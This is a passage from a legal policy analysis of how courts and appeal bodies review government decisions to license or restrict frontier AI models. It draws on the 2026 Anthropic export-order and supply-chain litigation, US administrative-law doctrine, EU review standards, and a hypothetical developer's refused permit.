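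The administration completed the framework for these reviews on August 1 but did not publish it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that officials previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that some of its evaluations need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information.

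The case for hiding the test questions is reasonable, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American agencies most. The case is much weaker for hiding the general criteria, the deadlines and the name of the official who hears objections. Tarn at least learned its pass mark when the agency refused its permit, but a small developer that cannot see these thresholds cannot tell whether it needs to take part, or argue that the NSA's director applied them wrongly.

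Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the group filed on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the list of participating companies, which it had requested on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. If the group wins, developers may learn the rules, but they will not gain a right to appeal decisions made under them.

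### Appeals against an export order

Before Commerce refuses an ordinary export license, it notifies the applicant that it intends to do so, gives its reasons as far as national security allows, and allows 20 days for a response. An "is informed" letter comes with none of these protections because it legally creates a license requirement rather than refusing a license. Anthropic could have applied for a license, but its models would have stayed switched off while it waited.

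Commerce's regulations also allow anyone directly harmed by an action of the department's export bureau to appeal in writing within 45 days to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary may hold an informal hearing and must give a written decision with reasons within a "reasonable time". The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. This procedure suits a dispute over a shipment of machine tools better than one over a model that may be out of date in months. It also lacks independence. Lutnick reportedly issued the June letter himself, so Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary to overrule a superior.

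Challenging an export order in court is even harder. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them, but under 50 U.S.C. 4821, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, most of it does not apply to export controls. Commerce therefore does not need to follow the APA's procedures for making rules and holding hearings, and a court cannot use the APA to set aside an export order as arbitrary and capricious. Even a developer that could prove Commerce had misread every test result would have no claim under the APA. A developer that broke the order would be entitled to a formal hearing before Commerce could fine it, but it would also risk prosecution, since a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

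Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing them. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce denied it due process by giving it no proper chance to respond. Having paying customers would have strengthened that claim, but a court that agreed might only have ordered Commerce to hear Anthropic's side and decide again. Anthropic could also have claimed that the order violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticizing the government. Commerce could readily have answered that the jailbreak gave it a reason to act that had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions.

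A developer can also claim that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers, but courts rarely accept this claim when the APA does not apply. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend Commerce's blacklisting of a Chinese textile company because the department had not made a sufficiently clear and extreme error. Under that test, Anthropic might have lost even if it had the better reading of "release". *Loper Bright* might not have helped, because the Supreme Court held in that case that the APA requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

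The known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that the models might count as "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from government control.

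Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on the merits. With both models back, the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could point to *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man to continue his lawsuit after the government took him off its No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Without this rule, an agency that can impose an order, lift it within three weeks and impose it again would seldom have to defend it. An appeal body for AI licenses would need to either decide within days or rule on orders no longer in force when the same dispute is likely to recur.

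### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court against the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Because he did so under two statutes, there were separate lawsuits in California and Washington.

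These measures restricted Anthropic's customers but did not stop the company from releasing models. They are still informative about licensing because courts could examine the government's evidence.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. Her order restored the position of February 27 but left the department free to replace Claude by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The administration appealed, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.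 However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin's final ruling of August 27, shows what can go wrong without a hearing. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the department's own rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

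His main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before installing it. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration to the court on March 17 and dropped it a week later. The department then relied on the risk of Anthropic poisoning a future version. An engineer from Anthropic could probably have corrected the original mistake in a short meeting.

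Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company due process. Anthropic did not have to prove a right to any contract, because the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Courts call this "stigma-plus". It could help a developer whom an agency publicly labels dangerous while revoking its license, but it would be less useful if the agency refused a license without publicly criticizing the developer.

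The judgment also rested on the statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin thought this meant covert acts and did not cover a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. The government had argued that judges owed its predictions about such risks the greatest deference, but she replied that even this could not save a decision with no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

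On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The statute in that case also covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive was required. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior whenever it trained a new version, and the department could not use the same version forever. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied. The different results therefore came largely from the wording of the two laws. If a licensing statute defined risk as broadly as the one in this case, a developer would have little chance of winning an appeal, whichever body heard it.

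The courts did disagree about procedure. Lin held that failing to hear Anthropic first was a serious error, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The D.C. Circuit found that the department could hold the hearing afterward because it needed to act quickly. It also considered any failure to follow the statute's notice rules harmless, since the department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, received a response and refused on June 3 to reconsider. Lin's view seems more realistic, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision is less likely to change it than one who is still deciding. A failed request for reconsideration is therefore weak evidence that an earlier hearing would have been useless.

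Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to require deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

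## How closely courts review technical decisions

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but the act would apply to a new federal licensing agency unless Congress exempted it too. If a developer challenged a license refusal in court under the act, the judge would follow a fairly settled routine of checking the agency's legal authority, the evidence it had, and the reasons it gave. Judges defer to the agency much more at some of these steps than at others.

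Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that a court must decide whether an agency had authority to act before asking whether it acted reasonably. The court must identify the statute that gives the agency its power, decide how far that power extends and check that the agency stayed within it, all without deferring to the agency. In Tarn's case, the judge would therefore first decide whether the computing used to produce its artificial training text counts toward the threshold.

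### The record and the reasons

If the agency had the power to decide, the judge then reviews the record, meaning the evidence and arguments the agency had at the time. Judges do not normally hear new witnesses or order new tests, so Tarn has to get its own rescoring of the 30 successful attacks into the record before the agency refuses the permit. A court would probably ignore a better analysis submitted afterward. The exceptions are narrow. Under *Overton Park*, a 1971 Supreme Court case, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before questioning officials about a decision they have already explained. Evidence that an evaluator hid past work for a rival might be enough, but an ordinary disagreement about test methods would not.

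The judge decides whether the refusal was arbitrary and capricious. The leading case on this test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, the federal car safety regulator ordered manufacturers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, most of which owners could easily detach and leave detached. The regulator concluded that the requirement would cost about $1 billion and might do little good, so it withdrew the order.

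All nine justices agreed that the regulator had made a plain mistake by not considering whether to require airbags if detachable belts were useless. Judges could notice that omission without knowing how an airbag works. The justices split five to four on whether the regulator had also been too quick to predict that drivers would leave the belts detached. William Rehnquist, writing for the four, added that a new administration may reassess a rule's costs and benefits as long as it stays within the law.

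Several faults on the *State Farm* list could arise in Tarn's case. If Tarn told the agency that its testers had counted vague answers as successes, and the agency never mentions this in its refusal, it has ignored an important part of the problem. If the agency marked Tarn down because its chief executive had criticized the government, it has relied on a factor the legislature did not intend. If the transcripts show that the model refused in 20 of the 30 answers counted as successes, the finding goes against the evidence, and the true rate is 1%. But if two specialists read the same answer and disagree about whether it would help an attacker, the judge will almost certainly accept the agency's reading. Tarn might also have a version of the airbags argument, for example that the agency never considered a permit limited to vetted customers.

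The agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. Suppose it refused the permit because 3% is above 1%, and its lawyers later tell the court that an attacker with a hundred tries would have a 95% chance of success. That is a better argument, but the judge cannot uphold the refusal on that basis. Judges forgive a badly written decision if they can follow the agency's reasoning, but they will not supply reasons the agency didn't give.

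### Predictions that nobody can check

Courts defer most when an agency predicts something that nobody can yet measure. In *Baltimore Gas*, decided the same month as *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume buried nuclear waste would never leak. The country had no burial site yet, and the Commission called the evidence that it would find a suitable one "tentative but favorable". It also admitted that water might get into a site and carry radioactive material out. The D.C. Circuit objected that, under this assumption, the risk of leaks could never lead a board to refuse a reactor a license, however uncertain the assumption was. The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit's decision without dissent.

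In a much-quoted sentence, which Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* reproduces, the Court told judges to be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to simple findings of fact. The Court had other reasons too. The Commission was using the zero for a limited purpose and had openly discussed what it did not know. The rest of the table was pessimistic. For example, it assumed that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed.

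Tarn's 3% is closer to a simple finding of fact, because testers made a thousand attempts and counted the results. A judge would leave predictions at the frontier of science to the agency unless its reasoning was very poor. These include how many attackers will try after release, how skilled they will be and how many people they might kill. An AI agency would be tempted to describe all of its work as frontier science, including the counting, but a careful judge would separate the counting from the predictions.

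This rule gives an agency the most freedom where it has the least evidence. A decent justification is that someone has to decide, and a judge knows even less than the agency. But the judge is deferring partly to choices that are not scientific. *Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law review article that criticized this extra deference, pointed out that technical judgments and ethical choices are intertwined in the standards of proof that agencies adopt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made such a choice when it decided that the chance of a leak was small enough to enter as zero.

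Judges have been fairly modest about their technical abilities. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 case about lead in gasoline, the D.C. Circuit described its job as holding agencies to "certain minimal standards of rationality" and said its judges had no training as chemists, biologists or statisticians. It did not demand a single study that settled the question, because science rarely produces one. Two members of the court, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how closely judges should examine technical evidence.

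### What *Loper Bright* changed

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a rule that made Atlantic herring fishermen pay for observers on their boats, which the statute did not clearly allow. Lower courts had accepted the government's reading of the statute because it was reasonable, which was enough under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough and consistent, but only as far as it persuades them.

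*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review test results. *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) points out that *Chevron* applied only to agencies' readings of ambiguous law. *The End of the Chevron Era*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes the Court's statement that the Administrative Procedure Act "does mandate" deferential review of policymaking and factfinding. Desai's *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* reads the whole opinion mainly as a statement of the courts' independence from the president, not as an attempt to destroy the administrative state.

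The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 could still matter a good deal on questions of law. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covers more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 38% when judges decided the question afresh. The gap probably exaggerates the doctrine's effect, because judges chose when to apply it and may have done so more readily when the agency had a good case. Even so, a developer with a plausible reading of the statute has better odds than before.

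Many licensing disputes mix law with fact. The 2024 model bill covers models with capabilities "at or very near" the frontier, and someone has to apply those words to benchmark scores. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on questions like this, such as whether newsboys counted as "employees". In *Loper Bright*, the Court described those cases as limited to their facts and admitted that it had not followed them consistently. A judge could call whether a model is near the frontier a question of meaning if she wanted to decide it herself, or a question of fact if she preferred to leave the benchmarks to the agency.

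Congress can reduce this problem by explicitly authorizing the agency to define terms. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may give an agency discretion to define a term, and judges then check that the agency has stayed within that discretion and given reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can write more detailed definitions than Congress and update them more easily. If the statute in Tarn's case had told the agency to specify which operations count as training, Tarn would be challenging a technical choice and would probably lose. If it only used the word "training", a judge will decide what the word means.

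### *Seven County* and *Wages and White Lion*

In May 2025, the Supreme Court called for more deference to agencies on technical judgments, less than a year after ending deference to them on questions of law. The case, *Seven County*, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the D.C. Circuit had faulted the Surface Transportation Board for not studying enough of the environmental effects. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Board did not have to study separate projects at either end of the line, such as new drilling, and that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of environmental studies. Eight justices agreed on the result, three of them in a separate opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven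 County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

Lawyers disagree about how new this deference was. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, was struck by how suddenly sweeping deference had become a "bedrock principle" for these justices. The case concerned a statute that requires agencies to study environmental harm but doesn't forbid them to cause it, so courts might defer less under a law that determines whether a company can sell its product.

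If courts do apply *Seven County* to AI, it will help agencies most in disputes over the scope of testing. Tarn might argue that the agency should have tested the model together with the filters and account checks that customers would meet, or that it should have compared the model with what a person can find in a library. Under *Seven County*, the agency would usually need to show only that it had chosen a reasonable scope and explained why.

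*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) is closer to AI licensing because it concerned refusals. Companies that sold flavored liquids for e-cigarettes needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission, and had to show that their products were appropriate for protecting public health. The agency refused them, largely because they lacked strong evidence that their flavors had enough added benefit for adult smokers, compared with tobacco flavor, to outweigh the attraction to children. The companies said the agency had changed the rules by suggesting in earlier guidance that they might not need long-term studies, then refusing them for lacking that kind of evidence. The Fifth Circuit agreed with the companies.

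The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It applied the rule, described in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026), that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change and explain it adequately. The Court found that the agency had not changed its position on the scientific evidence, because it had never promised in its guidance that any particular kind of evidence would be enough. This is bad for Tarn, because an agency that publishes a vague standard, such as "robust safeguards", and later applies a 1% limit may be in a stronger position than one that published 5% and then applied 1%. The rule gives agencies an incentive to say little in advance, which is a good reason for Congress to require published limits in the licensing statute.

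The companies did better on the agency's failure to read their plans for keeping the products away from children, which it had told them were important. The agency did not defend this before the Supreme Court, but argued that reading the plans would have made no difference. The justices sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit. If Tarn's agency demanded a plan for monitoring misuse after release and then ignored it, Tarn would have a similar complaint, and the agency could argue that reading the plan would not have changed its decision.

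### How secure *State Farm* is

Pierce thinks the Supreme Court could weaken the duty to give reasons, although he hopes it will not. The words "arbitrary and capricious" do not obviously require everything that judges now demand. In 1935, the Court upheld an agency's rule because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification, even though the agency had provided no findings or evidence. Before he joined the Court, Brett Kavanaugh criticized a related doctrine that requires agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule. He thought the doctrine might be good policy but had no basis in the text of the act.

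That second doctrine would matter a lot for AI. If an agency could propose a 1% limit without disclosing the experiments behind it, developers could object to the limit but not to the experiments. Congress could avoid this risk by writing a disclosure requirement into the licensing statute, with an exception for dangerous details.

Pierce also notes that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, who has been making more decisions personally. A restriction on an AI model that the president imposed directly might therefore not be subject to *State Farm* review. Pierce thinks this makes the duty to give reasons more valuable, because without it policies swing back and forth with each change of party. A pass mark for AI models could easily go from 1% to 5% and back in eight years.

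### When the license restricts speech

A developer can get much closer review if it persuades a court that the license restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to develop models and the text that people use models to write, but not the weights. If the First Amendment applies, they expect courts to treat licensing as an "administrative prior restraint". The government would then have to set clear standards, decide promptly, let the developer go to court, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A secret 1% limit would be hard to defend under those rules.

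The outcome might depend on what the tests measure. A rule that regulates how people speak, regardless of topic, has to serve an important government interest, while one that targets particular content has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Tests for biological weapons advice look at the content of a model's answers, so a judge might well apply the stricter standard. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and peacemaking to terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. But the judge would have to consider for herself whether a looser limit would have been enough, a question that ordinary review leaves to the agency.

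### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "Suits at common law". In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose fines for fraud in its own hearings, because fines are a kind of punishment that courts of law traditionally imposed and the claim resembled ordinary fraud. The Court recognizes an exception for "public rights". The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists immigration, foreign commerce, public benefits and patents among the categories this exception has covered.

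A license refusal probably needs no jury, because it takes no money from the developer and punishes nothing. It also has no clear equivalent among traditional lawsuits, and permission to release a dangerous product seems closer to a patent or a public benefit than to a claim for fraud. It is a little less certain that revoking an existing license needs no jury. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, by a lawyer whose organization filed a brief on the government's side in a later case, describes lower courts that have applied *Jarkesy* to more than fines. One court threw out the Federal Trade Commission's proceedings against a company for advertising "free" tax software, although the agency had ordered the company to stop and had not fined it.

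The U.S. Supreme Court has since drawn one limit, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). Two phone companies challenged fines of about $57 million and $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) procedure by eight votes to one, because the agency's fines do not bind anyone. A company can decline to pay, and the Justice Department must then sue and prove everything afresh to a jury. Meanwhile, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, had been able to garnish wages.

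Copying this last protection into an AI law would take some care. Under the 2024 model bill, panels score an applicant's reputation. If a panel could deduct points for an unpaid fine, refusing to pay would hurt the developer's application, and the fine would look much more binding. The FCC may still consider the facts behind an unpaid fine, as long as the company can contest them again, and an AI agency could do the same.

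Another case could go further. The Labor Department fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, half a million dollars over its treatment of temporary foreign workers. The question is whether the Constitution allows Congress to let the department hear such cases first, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC*. The justices seemed divided at the argument on November 10, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The government's lawyer called a rule that fines always belong in court "the nuclear option". The Supreme Court has not yet ruled.

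If AI fines go to juries, a judge and a jury could reach different answers to the same technical question. Suppose the agency finds that Tarn's training run passed the threshold, refuses the permit, and later fines Tarn for releasing the model anyway. The judge reviewing the refusal would accept the agency's figure if the evidence reasonably supported it. The jury would hear engineers from both sides and might decide on a lower figure. The FRONTIER Act addresses a similar problem by barring developers from disputing an emergency order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. A jury might then decide whether a company had kept its model running, but not whether the model was dangerous. *AT&T* does not clearly settle whether limiting the jury in this way would satisfy the Seventh Amendment.

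### The EU's "manifest error" test

European judges, who would review the Commission's decisions under the AI Act, look for a "manifest error" when a decision involves complex technical or economic assessments. This test sounds even more lenient, but in practice the judges can be quite thorough. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

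The EU's judges also look at how the Commission used its experts. In 1991, the Court of Justice annulled a decision that denied Munich's technical university duty-free import of an electron microscope. The experts the Commission relied on lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the university never had a chance to explain its needs to them. In *Pfizer* (2002), the lower court, now called the General Court, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. The court held that EU institutions may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

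Courts sometimes examine the calculations behind a technical decision. In 2022, the General Court annulled the classification of a form of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. The agency's scientific committee had used a rat study to calculate how much space the pigment took up in the animals' lungs. It used the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and take up more room. The Court of Justice left the annulment in place in 2025. Judges with no training in toxicology had found a real gap in the experts' reasoning, but a court that decides which density to use comes close to doing the science itself.

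This approach could help Tarn if the agency had miscounted vague answers, a specific error that a judge can follow. Tarn would gain little by arguing that 3% is safe. The EU's court could annul the decision over the miscount, but would leave the Commission to judge whether a 3% risk is acceptable. An American judge applying *State Farm* would probably reach the same results.

### How well judges do this work

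American courts uphold agencies most of the time, and the standard of review seems to matter less than one would expect. Pierce's 2011 survey of earlier research, *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?*, reported that agencies won about 64% of cases under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, 64% to 71% under the substantial-evidence test and 66% when courts decided afresh. Deference may still matter, because companies that face a deferential court may bring only their best cases, and agencies that expect close review may prepare better decisions. The figures also predate *Loper Bright* and include no AI cases, so they support at most a rough initial estimate that a refused developer would win perhaps one case in three.

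The developer's chances might also depend on who appointed the judges. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied appeals court votes from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board. They classified decisions as liberal or conservative, largely by who was challenging them. Democratic appointees voted to uphold 72% of the liberal decisions and 55% of the conservative ones. For Republican appointees, the figures were 58% and 72%. The differences were larger when all three judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party.

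This finding counts against the view that arbitrariness review is a neutral check on quality, but its implications for AI are less clear. Environmental and labor policy have divided the parties for decades, while AI safety has not yet divided them in a stable way. Under the study's definitions, a license refusal challenged by a company would count as liberal. But in 2026 a Republican administration restricted Anthropic, and Judge Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented when the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-chain designation. If the parties do divide over AI safety, the same voting pattern could appear in AI cases within a few years.

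For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges on how well they understood scientific evidence. Most judges supported their role in screening out bad scientific testimony. About 82% clearly understood general acceptance (whether scientists generally accept a method), and 71% understood peer review. Only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability (whether a test could prove a theory wrong) or error rates.

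A judge who does not understand error rates could easily believe that Tarn was just unlucky to fail 30 times in 1,000. But the survey is 25 years old, covered no federal judges, and concerned a different task, in which judges had to decide alone, often at short notice, whether a witness's method was sound. A judge who reviews a license refusal has a written record, law clerks, months to think, and briefs from two sides, each with good reason to explain the other's mistakes.

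Michael Baye and Joshua Wright's *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011) examined how often the losing side appealed in American antitrust cases from 1996 to 2006. Appeals were more common when the case depended on complex economic evidence and less common when the judge had taken a basic economics course, though the benefit of training was clear only in the simpler cases. An appeal is an imperfect sign of a bad decision, since complex cases may involve more money, and judges who sign up for economics courses may differ from those who do not. Still, a short course on AI testing might help judges avoid elementary mistakes about sample sizes, though it would not qualify them to choose between two ways of eliciting a model's hidden abilities.

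None of this shows that agency experts would do better. In *Do Expert Agencies Outperform Generalist Judges?* (2013), Wright and Angela Diveley found that the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust rulings fared worse on appeal than those of generalist federal judges. This comparison is also flawed, because the Commission hears fewer and perhaps harder cases, and the appeals went to generalist judges, who may find other generalists more persuasive. Still, anyone who assumes that expertise produces better decisions has to explain the result.

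Judges have advantages that do not depend on technical skill. Federal judges serve for life, and the official whose decision they review cannot dismiss them or cut their pay. The hearing officer in the FRONTIER Act has no such protection. Courts also showed in 2026 that they can draw out facts. In Anthropic's case before Judge Lin, the Department of War within a week gave up its claim about disabling Claude. She did not have to know how to install a model to notice that the government no longer stood by its main reason.

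Courts also publish their reasons. A court that reversed Tarn's refusal would have to explain which part of the scoring was unsound, and other developers, the agency and the court's critics could all use the explanation. Specialists can also write good opinions if the law requires them to, but judges do so routinely, and higher courts correct them in public.

Independence from the agency may be the most useful of these advantages in AI cases. Testers who have spent a year building a benchmark tend to believe in it, and colleagues who helped choose the 1% limit are unlikely to criticize it harshly. A judge has no stake in the benchmark or the limit. Most people who know enough to replace the judge have worked for the agency, the developer or one of the developer's few competitors, and Tarn made the same complaint about its evaluator.

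## A court that checks only whether the procedure was fair

One reader of the 2024 model bill proposed that specialists decide the technical questions, both at the start and on appeal, and that a court intervene only if they had treated the developer unfairly. Such a court would have less power than those that now review American and EU agencies, because it could not overturn a decision for going against the evidence. Tarn, the developer in the invented case, could still complain to the court about the unpublished 1% limit and the evaluator who used to work for a rival, but could not argue that the testers had counted vague answers as successes.

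American courts would almost certainly also decide for themselves whether the statute covers Tarn's model, which is a question of statutory interpretation rather than procedure or engineering.

### What a fair procedure includes

Tarn needs notice of what the agency proposes to do and why, early enough to respond. It needs access to the evidence, because notice that the model failed its safety tests is of little use without the 30 transcripts. It needs a chance to answer, in writing or at a hearing, while the agency can still change its decision. The decision-maker must have no stake in the result. The agency must also give reasons, so that Tarn can see whether anyone considered its answer.

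American law generally allows the same body to investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his license. An AI agency could likewise run the tests and judge the results. To show bias, Tarn would need something more specific, such as evidence that the evaluator still owned shares in the rival.

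To decide how much procedure the government owes, courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. These three factors come from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The government had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing his file, and he wanted a hearing first. The Court ruled that a hearing afterward was enough. The evidence in such cases consisted mostly of doctors' written reports, which an official can assess without meeting the patient. A person who won the later hearing also received all the missed payments.

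Tarn's commercial interest is large, though less pressing than a disabled worker's income. But Tarn could not recover three months in which its rivals released better models, so a hearing after the refusal would repair less of the damage than it did for people like Eldridge.

There is a risk of a mistake because two specialists can easily read the same vague answer differently. Letting Tarn see the transcripts and comment on them would take little effort and might change the count. A live hearing on this point would add much less, because anyone can reread a transcript. A hearing would be more useful for questioning the evaluator, whose honesty is in doubt.

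The government has an enormous interest in preventing a catastrophe, but that does not justify refusing to hear an applicant. Tarn's model stays unreleased while the agency listens, so taking two more weeks does not make the public less safe. Tarn's own model wrote the answers, so the agency has little reason to worry that showing them to Tarn would spread dangerous information. The prompts that got past the safeguards are more sensitive, because Tarn could use them to train the next version to pass the test. The agency could show Tarn the answers and only a sample of the prompts.

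On balance, *Mathews* supports a written procedure with access to the transcripts, plus a short hearing on the evaluator. That is cheaper than a trial and would catch most of the mistakes Tarn alleges.

A developer might also complain that the agency licensed a rival with the same results. Mark and Scher discuss *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment. Mark and Scher think a similar claim against an AI agency would almost certainly fail, but they advise regulators to document the evidence behind each refusal in case one developer receives more refusals than the others.

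### Why a license holder has more protection than an applicant

*Mathews* applies only to someone with an interest that the Constitution protects, and a first-time applicant may not have one. Mark and Scher give the example of David Roth, whom a Wisconsin university hired to teach for one year and then did not rehire. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him neither a hearing nor an explanation, because his contract had promised him nothing beyond that year.

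Congress also gives license holders considerably more procedural protection than applicants. Section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, entitles an applicant to a decision within a reasonable time and to "due regard" for its rights. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, however, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify the action, and give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying.

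Suppose the agency had licensed Tarn's model, and a year later the agency's testers found a new attack that worked 3% of the time. Under section 558(c), the agency would normally have to describe the problem and let Tarn add a filter or retrain the model before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. An applicant whose model has the same failure rate has no right to fix it before the agency rejects the application, although it can apply again.

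The section also keeps an expiring license for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides on renewal, if the holder applies on time. This would cover API access, though perhaps not a single training run. Mark and Scher recommend licenses that lapse unless the developer renews them, so that nobody acquires a permanent entitlement. That would work only if the agency processed renewals quickly, because a slow agency would extend every license by default.

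The right to notice and a chance to comply does not apply to willful violations or when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI agency could cite safety in nearly every case. The Constitution allows similar exceptions. Mark and Scher write that the Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food before hearing from the owner, and they expect the Court to give officials at least as much leeway with a model that poses an imminent danger.

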